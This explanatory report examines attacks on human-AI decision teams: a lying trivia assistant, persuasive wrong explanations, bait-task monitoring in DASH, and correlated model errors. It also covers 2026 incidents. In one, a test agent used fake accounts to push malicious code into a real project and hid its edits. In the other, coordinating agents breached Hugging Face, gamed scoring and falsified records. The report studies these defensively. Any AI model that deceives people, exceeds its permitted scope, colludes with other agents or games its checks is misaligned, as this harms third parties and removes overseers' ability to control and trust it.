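An attack that causes fewer errors in the assistant's advice can still do more harm if people follow more of the wrong advice. Suppose a crude attack makes the assistant wrong about 20 invoices in every 100, and a clerk follows 5 per cent of the wrong advice, so she makes one wrong decision. A subtle attack makes the assistant wrong about only 4 invoices in every 100, but she follows 75 per cent of the wrong advice and makes three wrong decisions. A test of the assistant alone would show five times as many errors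 under the crude attack, although the subtle attack leads to three times as many wrong decisions.

Fan and colleagues also argued that an attack has to be judged over a series of decisions. People check the AI's advice less after a run of good advice. If it makes conspicuous errors, they stop relying on it, so the attacker can no longer influence them through it. In the researchers' simulations, more frequent attacks were not always more effective.

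Losing a useful AI is also a harm, so their term for this effect, "self-limiting", is too reassuring. In the earlier example, the analyst missed 2 of every 100 malicious emails when she worked with the AI and 20 when she ignored it. An attacker who provokes enough obvious errors to make her ignore the AI can increase her misses tenfold, even if she never believes any false advice. A test of the joint decision therefore has to continue after people have noticed the attack.

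Based on earlier research on reliance, Fan and colleagues predict that people will accept advice on low-risk tasks, such as sorting email, with little scrutiny. They expect people to check advice more closely when mistakes would be serious and there is time, and less closely when the deadline is tight. Triage in a security operations centre favours an attacker because the stakes seem low and there is little time.

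### An AI teammate that lied

Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Lie*, tested false advice on 75 university students. The students played 25 rounds of trivia in teams of three with an AI assistant. In each round they answered alone, saw the AI's answer and discussed the question. Each student then divided influence points among the three players and the AI, and the team scored the points given to whoever was right.

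This scoring counts partial trust as well as outright agreement. Suppose each student has 100 points and gives 40 to the AI and 20 to each player. If two players are right and the AI is wrong, the team scores 120 out of 300. If the students had ignored the AI and divided their points equally among the players, the team would have scored 200.

For the first 10 rounds the AI did not attack, and 75 per cent of its answers were right. In the other 15 rounds, software decided when the AI should lie by predicting how the team's trust would change. For 12 teams, the prediction came from a formula inspired by earlier research on trust, and for 13 teams, it came from a model trained on players' behaviour.

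Average scores fell in both groups. The fall was statistically significant with the trained model (p < 0.01) but not with the formula (p = 0.12), and the difference between the two attacks was significant (p < 0.05). Musaffar and colleagues show the size of the fall only in charts, without stating a percentage.

Every team faced an attack in the last 15 rounds, so tiredness or a change in the questions may explain part of the fall. The study also did not compare the attacks with an AI that made the same number of mistakes at random. The gap between the two attacks suggests that the choice of when to give false advice mattered, but a drop in the AI's accuracy alone would also have hurt the teams.

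The students became suspicious as the AI's errors accumulated and gave fewer points to its answers, a trend that was statistically significant under the stronger attack (p < 0.001). Their suspicion limited the harm each further lie could do, and the attacker had to avoid blunders that would end its influence. But the teams did not learn to give more weight to their best player or less to their worst. Musaffar and colleagues concluded that distrust of the AI came too late, after it had done significant harm.

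The students saw the correct answer after every round, an advantage that analysts usually lack. The attacker also had an advantage, because it had the accurate record it needed of who had been right. For reasons like this, Musaffar and colleagues think their attack would be largely ineffective in real settings.

They also tested language models by having a single model moderate each recorded human game. The model received the players' past results, chat and answers, and divided the influence points. The researchers withheld the questions because the models had probably seen the answers in training.

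Over all 25 rounds, DeepSeek-R1 scored slightly better than the human teams, while GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini scored slightly worse. All four did significantly worse under attack. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which write out their reasoning before answering, fell the most, but they also had further to fall because they scored highest without an attack. These are older models, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. Still, it is a reason to test an AI moderator under attack before relying on it to protect a team.

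### Persuasive reasons for wrong answers

The trivia assistant gave the teams answers, but an AI can also give reasons, which may persuade people even when the answer is wrong. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) reports a study in which 205 people each read 40 multiple-choice questions with an AI's answer and a short explanation. Ten answers were right and 30 were wrong. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what they had based the rating on.

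Participants most often said they relied on the explanation, doing so in about 65 per cent of cases whether the answer was right or wrong. In those cases, average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. When participants relied on their own knowledge, trust fell from 5.76 for right answers to 4.47 for wrong ones.

Trust also depended on the question:

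| Type of question | Average trust, wrong answer | Average trust, right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions, all subjects | 3.69 | 4.98 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 |

On hard questions, participants trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones, by 0.20 points. They also trusted wrong answers more than right ones in medicine and business. Fan and colleagues suggest that explanations in such subjects can sound factual and authoritative but be hard to check. In mathematics, a reader may be able to find the faulty step.

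The figure of 99 per cent needs care because participants chose their reason after seeing the answer. Someone who spotted a mistake would often say that she had used her own knowledge, so the group that relied on the explanation was left with the people who noticed nothing. Across all 40 questions, whatever reason participants gave, trust was about 0.37 points lower for wrong answers than for right ones, so people did notice something, though not much.

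Every wrong answer the participants rated came with an explanation, so the study can't show how much trust the explanations added. The participants also didn't have to make a decision, so a rating of 5 might mean that someone would act on the answer or only that it sounded reasonable. Bono's phishing trial gives firmer evidence that false reassurance changes decisions, because his analysts had to classify each email.

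Participants with the least formal education rated wrong answers only 0.19 points below right ones, compared with 0.56 for those with a bachelor's degree and 0.59 for those with a master's. Among people aged 18 to 24, the gap was 0.14 and could have been due to chance. It was 1.07 among those aged 65 and over, but that group was small. Some participants came from Amazon's marketplace for online jobs, so the earlier doubts about such workers' incentives apply here.

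Fan and colleagues also count people who trusted AI strongly from the start among the most vulnerable. This group rated wrong answers higher than other groups did, at 4.61 on average. But it rated right answers at 5.78, a gap of 1.17, which was the largest of any group sorted by initial trust. These participants trusted both right and wrong answers more than the sceptics did, but were also better at distinguishing between them. Which group is more vulnerable depends on how much trust people need before they act on an answer.

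Explanations that resembled expert writing, with a neutral tone and citations or statistics, were best at keeping people's trust, while flattery and sympathy were generally less effective. A reviewer therefore shouldn't treat a citation in an AI's explanation as evidence until somebody has opened the source. Fan and colleagues propose that software look up every citation and figure and mark those it can't verify. They have not tested this or their other proposed defences.

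### Fake reviewers on a real software project

In July 2026, deception by an AI agent reached people outside a laboratory. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had asked agents to find protected data in simulated networks. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

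In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. Anyone can propose a change to such a project, but a maintainer has to approve it. The agent created fake identities and used them to pressure the maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

The challenger was Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). He warned the maintainer that the change contained malware. Two accounts disagreed with him, one of them posing as an ordinary user who had reviewed the code. Demir did not know that an AI agent was running both, and he began to doubt his conclusion. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, used Anthropic's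 Claude to help evaluate it, and confirmed he was right. The maintainer rejected the change.

A diagram from AISI's technical report, reproduced in Willison (2026), shows that the agent planned the second account's comment to look like independent feedback, then used the first account to thank the second for its "independent verification". It also shows that the agent briefly had access to the environment in which the suspicious user tested the code. If he had run the code on his everyday computer, the test could have put his files at risk.

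The test conditions made this behaviour more likely than it would be in ordinary use. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous cyber activity. It had not told the agents to avoid social engineering (manipulating people to gain access). In some runs, a badly configured prompt made the task appear impossible within its intended limits, but the agents behaved similarly in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. The agents did not break out of their test environment, because they already had access to the internet.

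The refusal shows that people can stop a deceptive agent even when it argues through several identities, but not how often they would. This was one proposal to one project, and a stranger helped the maintainer by running the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it judged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was "narrow" and depended on people's vigilance. It is also hard to generalize from the rate of 10 runs in 122 to agents that work with their filters on.

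AISI's technical report left open how far the agent recognised that its targets were real people. In a further investigation published on 23 October, AISI (2026) researchers gave Mythos 5 a summary of its actions so far and let it continue (The Indian Express, *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, 2026). Telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not reduce the rate of attacks. When asked, the model agreed that attacking would be harmful, but attacked anyway.

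Anthropic ran its own replays from one point in the transcript. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of these replays, while three other models did so in 0 to 13 per cent. The agent's earlier attempts had already failed by that point, so these rates do not estimate how often a new task would lead to an attack, but they suggest that the choice of model matters a great deal.

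A later model behaved similarly in simulation. *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on software outside its task in 29.2 per cent of AISI's runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Astra also used fake accounts to post comments disputing accurate security reviews. AISI had again switched off the filters that block such activity, and the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

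### Evidence from an independent source

Demir settled the dispute by running the code. Neither account could change the result by arguing, but a third opinion in the discussion might have come from the same agent.

Approvals are stronger evidence that a change is safe when the reviewers are independent. Suppose a maintainer thinks a proposed change is as likely to be malicious as safe, and an honest reviewer is four times as likely to approve a safe change as a malicious one. Each independent approval then multiplies the odds of safety by four, so after two approvals the odds are 16 to 1, or 94 per cent. But if whoever proposed the change controls both reviewers, they will approve it whether it is safe or not, so their approvals carry no information and the probability stays at 50 per cent.

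A second AI is not automatically an independent source. If it reads the same invoice as the first, the same hidden instruction may mislead both. If it reads only the first AI's summary, it misses whatever that summary left out. It gives better evidence when it works from a record that the attacker couldn't alter, such as the supplier bank details that the company stored last year. Similarly, the screenshots in the university SOC were useful because the language model that wrote the draft could not produce them.

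Asking the AI whether its advice is honest helps much less. Mythos 5 could say that an attack would be harmful and then carry it out, so its answers predicted its actions poorly.

A person's own knowledge can also serve as independent evidence. In the study of adversarial explanations, participants who relied on what they already knew lowered their trust in wrong answers by 1.29 points. But the researchers did not assign people to use their own knowledge, and those who did probably knew more about the question, so telling a novice to trust her own judgement wouldn't give her the same protection.

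Independent checks take time, so an organisation has to choose what to check. If the clerk handles 100 invoices a day and telephoning a supplier takes five minutes, calling about every invoice would take more than eight hours. If only three invoices list a new account for payment, calling about those takes 15 minutes. She should use the phone number already on file, because the attacker may answer the one printed on the invoice.

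### Checks on known cases

An organisation can also test an adviser by mixing in cases whose answers it already knows. If the adviser lies about a share *s* of cases and can't tell the test cases from real ones, the chance of catching at least one lie in *n* tests is:

Chance of detection = 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

If the machine gives false advice in 20 per cent of cases, a tester needs 14 tests for a 95 per cent chance of catching it. If it does so in 5 per cent of cases, the tester needs 59 tests for the same chance.

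A single failure isn't proof of an attack, because honest systems make mistakes. An honest adviser with an error rate of 2 per cent has a 70 per cent chance of failing at least one of 59 tests. The organisation has to compare the number of failures with the usual error rate and investigate the cause before it concludes that someone has tampered with the adviser.

The tests also have to continue. The AI in the trivia game did not attack for 10 rounds, so any test in that period would have found only its normal errors. Even continuous testing will miss an attacker who interferes with just one payment, unless a test case closely resembles that payment. Known cases are better at finding a general fault or a pattern of lies.

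Security tests can measure the joint decision of analyst and AI if analysts see the test cases too. Testing the AI alone would leave out the analyst's choice to follow or reject its advice, which determines the harm. A security operations center could show analysts a few cases with deliberately wrong advice and record how often they follow it, as Bono did in his trial. It would have to do this in a copy of the queue, or reverse the results at once, so that nobody acts on the planted advice.

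### Shared models and the DASH simulation

People notice false advice more easily when they know what the adviser is supposed to be doing. They can get this knowledge from a shared mental model, which is a common understanding of each member's role, current task and view of the situation. For example, a clerk might know that her assistant's job is to compare bank details with the supplier record and report any difference. If it advises her to replace the details on the record, she can see that the advice falls outside its job and decline to act on it without refuting its reasons.

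Written limits help people recognise when a machine exceeds them, but may not prevent it from doing so. AISI rewrote its instructions to GPT-6 Astra to say that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. According to Help Net Security, the model still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets. It had often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval, although the testers understood the reply differently.

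Wan, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *DASH*, combined a shared model with checks on known cases. They simulated a surveillance team made up of unmanned ground vehicles, an AI agent, a human analyst and a command centre. The vehicles photograph objects, and the AI agent classifies them. When its uncertainty passes a set threshold, it asks the analyst, and DASH combines the two views with this formula:

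P = b + a × u

For each type of object, *b* is the AI's belief, *a* is the analyst's probability, and *u* is the AI's uncertainty. The beliefs and the uncertainty add up to 1. Suppose the AI assigns 0.5 to "truck" and 0.2 to "car", which leaves 0.3 for uncertainty. The analyst assigns 0.2 to "truck" and 0.8 to "car". The results are 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.56 for a truck and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44 for a car.

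On its own, this arrangement protects poorly against a corrupted AI, because the AI's uncertainty determines how much influence the analyst has. If the AI gives a wrong answer with an uncertainty of 0.02, the analyst can change each probability by at most two percentage points, and the AI may never consult her.

DASH therefore gives every member "bait tasks" with known answers. The vehicles have to find planted objects, the AI agent answers validation prompts, and the analyst classifies known images. The command centre lowers a member's trust score when its results are poor. If the score falls below a threshold, the centre reinstalls the vehicle's software, retrains the AI or replaces the analyst. Spare vehicles, AI agents and analysts keep the mission running in the meantime.

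Wan and colleagues compared DASH with a shared model alone, with no shared model and with a basic system. The paper's abstract reports about 80 per cent mission success for DASH under heavy attack, eight times the rate of the basic system. Its list of contributions reports 60 per cent under frequent attack, a sixfold improvement. Both pairs of figures imply a success rate of about 10 per cent for the basic system, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. The paper also reports that the shared model improved mission success by 25 per cent and that the bait tasks cut the rate of compromised members by up to 70 per cent.

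DASH selects the option with the highest score, calculated as weighted success minus weighted cost, so the choice of weights can decide whether a person reviews the case. In the researchers' example, AI analysis succeeds 67 per cent of the time at a cost of 0.3, and human review succeeds every time at a cost of 3. With weights of 0.7 on success and 0.3 on cost, the AI scores 0.38 and human review scores −0.2, so DASH selects the AI. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the scores are 0.57 and 0.60, so it selects human review. An organisation that sets the cost of an analyst's time too high would remove the check that catches the AI's mistakes.

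The simulation can show that the parts of DASH work together under the conditions its designers chose, including how often attacks occur, how a compromised member behaves and how long recovery takes. The designers also assumed that the command centre runs in protected hardware, and their threat model covers attacks on the vehicles, the AI and the analyst but not the centre. In a real organisation, an attacker who reached the centre could learn which tasks were bait and give truthful advice only on those.

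People would be even harder to simulate. Real analysts may resent secret tests, learn to recognise the test images or become more careful because they expect to be tested. A tired analyst who misclassifies several known images could get the same trust score as one an attacker has recruited, and DASH would replace both.

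## What happens when many people and agents interact

DASH tests the members of a team one at a time and replaces any that fail. But a group can fail even when every member passes. Ten analysts may each classify the test images well and still miss the same attack because they all read the same faulty summary.

*A new sociology of humans and machines* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2024) reviews research on human-machine social systems, groups in which many people and many machines act independently and influence one another. It argues that nobody can reliably predict what such a group will do by adding up how its members behave alone.

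Machines act differently from people, and people treat them differently than they treat each other. Machines also respond to other machines, and their presence can change how people treat one another. This last effect could hurt defenders. The student who exposed malicious code in the AI Security Institute incident was a stranger to the project's maintainer. If maintainers start to suspect that every helpful stranger is an AI agent, they may ignore a similar warning.

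### Trading programs that react alike

High-frequency trading programs make large numbers of very fast trades to profit from small pricing errors. According to Tsvetkova and colleagues, they usually help the market by making it easier to find a buyer or seller, lowering the cost of trading and correcting temporary price errors. But most of them react similarly to the same public information, so their trades are more alike than those of human traders.

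Suppose a share price falls by 1 per cent, and 100 trading programs are set to sell after a fall of that size. Each sale is a reasonable way for one owner to limit losses, but together the sales push the price down another 1 per cent, which triggers programs set to sell after a 2 per cent fall. The price keeps falling, although no owner wanted a crash.

In the flash crash of 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered in less than an hour. Tsvetkova and colleagues report that trading programs amplified the price swings but did not cause the crash.

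Companies also use similar security tools and subscribe to the same lists of malicious internet addresses. Suppose one of these lists includes a payment company's address by mistake, and agents at 200 businesses block it within a minute. Each agent has followed a sensible rule, and each business can easily undo its own block. But the effect on the payment company is much like an attack that takes its service offline.

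Programs that block addresses only sometimes create the kind of feedback seen in markets. Every sale in a market changes the price that other programs read, but blocking an address doesn't normally make it look more malicious. If the list's publisher counts each block as a new report of malice, though, one mistake will appear to have been confirmed 200 times. As with a SOC's stored tickets, the publisher can prevent this by counting each source of evidence only once.

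Security also differs from trading because attackers deliberately search for weaknesses that many defenders share. If an attacker finds a message that one company's AI system wrongly marks as safe, they can send it to every company that uses the same system.

### Two reviewers who miss the same attacks

Organisations often add a second reviewer to catch the first one's mistakes. If each misses 10 per cent of attacks and their misses are independent, both miss 0.10 × 0.10 = 1 per cent. If their misses are correlated, the rate is:

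Joint miss rate = p² + r p(1 − p)

Here *p* is each reviewer's miss rate and *r* is the correlation between their misses. The formula follows from the definition of correlation, which in this case is the joint miss rate minus p², divided by p(1 − p). When *r* is 0, the misses are independent, and when it is 1, both reviewers miss exactly the same attacks. With *p* at 10 per cent, the results are:

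| Correlation (r) | Attacks that both miss | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

At a correlation of 0.5, 55 of every 1,000 attacks get past both reviewers, compared with 10 if their misses are independent.

A shared AI summary can create a correlation this high. Suppose the summary omits the decisive evidence in 5 per cent of attacks, and two analysts who rely on it miss all of those attacks. In the other 95 per cent, their errors are independent, and each analyst misses about 5.3 per cent of those attacks. Each analyst's overall miss rate is still 10 per cent, but both miss about 5.3 per cent of all attacks, giving a correlation of 0.47. Adding more analysts who read the same summary cannot bring the joint miss rate below 5 per cent.

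Having the second analyst read the original email would help more. If her misses were independent of the first analyst's, the share of attacks that both miss would fall to 1 per cent. In practice the share would probably stay higher, because some attacks are hard for everyone to recognise.

In Bono's phishing trial, the miss rate was 46 per cent with a false "not malicious" verdict and 17 per cent without one. These rates give an idea of how much a shared verdict can matter. If two analysts saw the false verdict but otherwise judged independently, both would miss the same email about 21 per cent of the time (0.46²), compared with about 3 per cent if neither had seen it (0.17²).

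### How often AI models share mistakes

A second AI model may not give an independent opinion. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice legal questions. When models answered the same question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

A majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. If 15 models were each right 70 per cent of the time and made independent errors, a majority vote would be right about 95 per cent of the time. Shared errors are probably only part of the reason the real vote did badly, because weaker models' votes also counted as much as stronger models' votes. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but a user would have to know which model to believe on each question.

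The 87 per cent figure measures how often two models agree when both are wrong. It is not a value of *r*, which depends on how often they are wrong about the same cases. If the only possible verdicts are "malicious" and "harmless", two reviewers who are both wrong about a case always agree, whatever the value of *r*.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models agreed when both were wrong. Agreement was substantially higher for models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. It was also higher for more accurate models, so a company that buys the two best models may find that they share more errors than it expected.

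Some errors that models appear to share are faults in the test. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models, all now old, and found that all of them missed the same 160 questions out of more than 12,000. On one question, all 37 chose the same one of nine wrong options, and on six others, 36 did. Flawed questions accounted for some of this agreement.

These studies used exam questions, so a SOC can't use their results to predict its own value of *r*. It can estimate *r* from attacks with known answers. If two tools each miss 100 of 1,000 attacks, including 40 that both miss, the joint miss rate is 4 per cent and *r* is (0.04 − 0.01) ÷ 0.09, or 0.33.

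### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being told to. OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone.

The main accounts of what the agents did are OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, conducted its investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

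OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them used a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. More than 50 agents found the board within a few hours of the first message. Between 8 and 13 July, the agents using the board sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of these agents took part in the attack.

Many agents had a similar reason to look for help, because OpenAI had unintentionally given them impossible tasks. According to OpenAI, no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, or 22 per cent. These made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents tried to trick the automatic scoring system into passing them, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that system worked.

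Up to this point, the agents resembled the trading programs in that similar models reacted alike to the same obstacle. But unlike the trading programs, the agents also organised themselves. They assigned each other work, and one agent sent about 10 per cent of all assignments during its active periods. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

The board also spread discoveries quickly. If each informed agent had told two others every hour, one agent's discovery would have taken six hours to reach 729 agents (3⁶). A post on a shared board can reach all its readers at once. On 11 July, after one agent posted that it had reproduced a way into Hugging Face's systems, hundreds of others abandoned different projects to join the attack. A false record could spread the same way through the shared memory of a SOC's agents.

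METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. More than 90 per cent of them joined in, some perhaps only briefly. Their decisions were not independent, because the agents ran on a small number of models and read the same messages. If a company had used several of these agents to check each other's behaviour, their agreement would have been poor evidence that the behaviour was safe.

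METR's figures are estimates. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they described as often unreliable. The analysis used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, so the reviewer may have missed some of the same things as the agents it reviewed. METR found that its automated search had missed some cases of agents falsifying their own records. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's account, but METR stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

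### What people noticed and when

Staff at both companies noticed parts of what was happening before anyone connected them. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the attack from the victim's side. The table combines this account with OpenAI's and METR's.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and unauthorised internet access | Agents continued to exchange messages in June |
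| 27 June | An alert led OpenAI staff to a cyber test in which agents were using an improvised message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI staff found that someone had taken over an internal service | OpenAI shut the service down, made repairs and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 13 July | Hugging Face was responding to an intrusion that its AI-assisted monitoring had detected | Hugging Face cut off the agents' access |
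| 16 July | Hugging Face knew that AI agents had attacked it, but not whose they were | It published an account of the attack |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI revealed unusual activity on its own systems | Staff investigated, with no sign yet of a link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI staff found Hugging Face login details among the agents' files | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face and blocked the test |
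| 21 July | OpenAI concluded that its agents were involved | It disclosed the incident publicly |

The agents moved much faster than the people investigating them. Starting on Saturday 11 July, they took less than 13 hours to go from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to controlling parts of several groups of machines. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until nine days after it began.

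The 27 June alert came two weeks before the intrusion, so the agents' speed doesn't explain why OpenAI failed to prevent the attack. Staff understood enough to find both the test and the message board, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not recognise the importance of the agents' communication. A faster alert would have helped little if the people who received it still let the test continue.

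Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed or failed to act on these signs. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, it could have responded faster to some early signals. The signs are easier to recognise listed together than arriving separately among other alerts. But staff knew on 5 July that an internal service had been compromised, and OpenAI resumed cyber tests two days later.

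### Rate limits and automatic stops

The number of actions an attacking agent takes before someone stops it is its rate of action multiplied by the time people take to respond. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions over roughly 108 hours, an average of 163 an hour. At this rate, agents take about 80 actions while a responder investigates for half an hour, and almost 1,000 if an overnight alert goes unanswered for six hours.

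A rate limit reduces the number of actions agents can take, but it has to apply to the whole group. If 700 agents can each take 10 actions an hour, together they can take 7,000. A group limit of 50 an hour would allow only 25 in the half hour before a responder intervenes. Even 25 could be too many, because copying one administrator's password may do more harm than 1,000 failed login attempts.

Rate limits can also slow a defence, so a SOC might apply them mainly to actions that are hard to reverse. Neither OpenAI nor METR measured how much of the Hugging Face attack a rate limit would have prevented.

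Tsvetkova and colleagues describe a similar proposal for financial markets, in which exchanges would process trades in batches at slower intervals, reducing the advantage of the fastest programs. A SOC could likewise hold its agents' less urgent changes for 10 minutes and show them to an analyst as a group. She might approve one request to block a payment company's address without much thought, but would probably question 200 identical ones. The delay would be unacceptable if ransomware were already encrypting files.

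Automatic stops reduce the response time instead. OpenAI is expanding software that monitors its models' reasoning and actions, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity appearing. If the staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the default of 27 June, when the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. If both steps took the full 30 minutes, agents working at the average rate of the Hugging Face attack would take about 160 actions before the pause.

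OpenAI is also developing a way to end tests automatically if staff don't respond quickly. Most of these measures are either planned or new, so their effect on real incidents is unknown.

OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. No outsider has confirmed this, and an alert doesn't guarantee that anyone will stop the agents. In preliminary experiments on records from the incident, OpenAI also tested a second model that reviews risky actions before they execute. This model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

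That is the closest any of these controls comes to a measured benefit, because the reviewer can act as fast as the agent. But OpenAI tested the reviewer on actions already known to be dangerous, so a SOC would also need to know how often it blocks harmless work. If the same developer built the reviewer and the agent, their errors may be correlated.

An attacker could also trigger an automatic stop on purpose. Suppose a hospital's defensive agents shut down after three serious alarms. Someone who can cause three alarms can disable the defence before attacking. The hospital would be safer if a stop prevented the agents from making changes but let them keep monitoring the network and alerting staff.

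### Varied tools

Using different tools can keep one fault from disabling a whole system. Tsvetkova and colleagues describe an example from Wikipedia. When ClueBot NG, a program that removes vandalism, stopped working for a time, other programs, people using semi-automatic tools and ordinary editors eventually removed the vandalism, though more slowly than usual. This example doesn't show how much protection varied tools would give against an attacker.

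During its own investigation, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands. It then used GLM-5.2, a model it could download and run on its own computers. Buying access to several of the commercial models would not have helped if their filters all reacted the same way.

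With this model, Hugging Face analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, and it estimates that the work would usually have taken days. It did not publish a comparison with analysts doing the same work by hand. It recommends that defenders choose and test, before an incident, a model they can run themselves.

More tools can also create more work. Suppose two detectors each independently flag 5 per cent of harmless emails. If a security operations centre (SOC) investigates every email that either detector flags, the false-alarm rate rises to 9.75 per cent. For 99,900 harmless emails, that means about 9,740 false alarms instead of 4,995. The SOC misses fewer attacks only if it has enough people to investigate the extra alerts.

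A second tool adds little if it reads the same corrupted record as the first, even if it comes from a different developer, so using different sources of evidence may help more than using different models.

### Incident reports between organisations

Hugging Face and OpenAI each had information that the other lacked. Hugging Face had records of the attack on its systems but did not know who was responsible. OpenAI had the agents' files but did not know at first that the agents had attacked another company. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

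The two companies made the connection on 20 July by comparing technical traces. OpenAI reported the login details it had found, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. Hugging Face had also seen the name of an OpenAI server and an outside account that appeared in OpenAI's investigation. Beaumont had criticised Anthropic for omitting details of this kind from its report on the 2025 espionage campaign.

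The exchange helped identify the source within about a day of OpenAI's 19 July alert, but by then the intrusion at Hugging Face had been over for a week. This is good evidence that sharing specific traces can connect two investigations, though we can't tell from one case how much time such reporting usually saves. If OpenAI had shared what it knew about the agents' behaviour in late June or early July, other companies might have had time to prepare.

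OpenAI first disclosed the message board at a security conference on 5 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI and METR published their full accounts on 26 August, almost six weeks after Hugging Face's announcement.

METR wants developers to allow independent investigations after serious incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that the investigations would examine whether agents had worked together, whether training had encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, so it suggests publishing narrower findings sooner.

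METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack was narrower than this. Its agreement with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether the planned fixes would work. The investigation also depended on OpenAI's willingness to give investigators access. METR acknowledged that, while writing and editing its report, it had considered whether the report might discourage other developers from inviting outside investigators. It said this had influenced some of its decisions, but it stood by its conclusions.

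## Who is responsible when a joint decision fails

Investigators can work out what a group of agents did and still leave open who is responsible for it. The word "responsible" covers at least four questions, and people often disagree because they are answering different ones:

- Who caused the harm?
- Who could have prevented it, given what they knew and how much time they had?
- Who must explain it to the victims and the public?
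- Who must pay, through compensation or a penalty?

Suppose an accounts clerk pays a fake £40,000 invoice because hidden text in it led her AI assistant to mark it as genuine. The payment record contains only the clerk's name, but the attacker caused the loss, with her unwitting help. Her finance director could have prevented it by requiring a phone call before any payment to a new account. The assistant's developer may be the only one who can explain why the hidden text worked. Her employer bears the loss unless a bank, an insurer or a court shifts it to someone else.

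The philosophers Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) also distinguish four responsibility gaps that AI can open: in blame, in people's ability to explain their own decisions, in public bodies' accountability to citizens, and in the duty to prevent harm. Closing one gap doesn't close the others. For example, an insurer can cover a loss without anyone learning how to prevent the next one.

### The responsibility gap

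A responsibility gap exists when a machine does harm and no person had enough knowledge or control to deserve the blame. The term comes from Andreas Matthias's 2004 paper *The responsibility gap*. We normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because they can predict what it will do. Matthias argued that this reasoning fails for machines that learn, since their makers and operators can no longer predict their behaviour, even in principle. He thought society must either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

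The main objection is that people can be responsible for a risk without predicting the particular harm. A haulage company that sends out a lorry with untested brakes doesn't know where the lorry will crash, but the company is still to blame if it does. Likewise, a developer that gives an agent internet access and switches off its safeguards may not know which website the agent will attack, but can know that an attack is possible.

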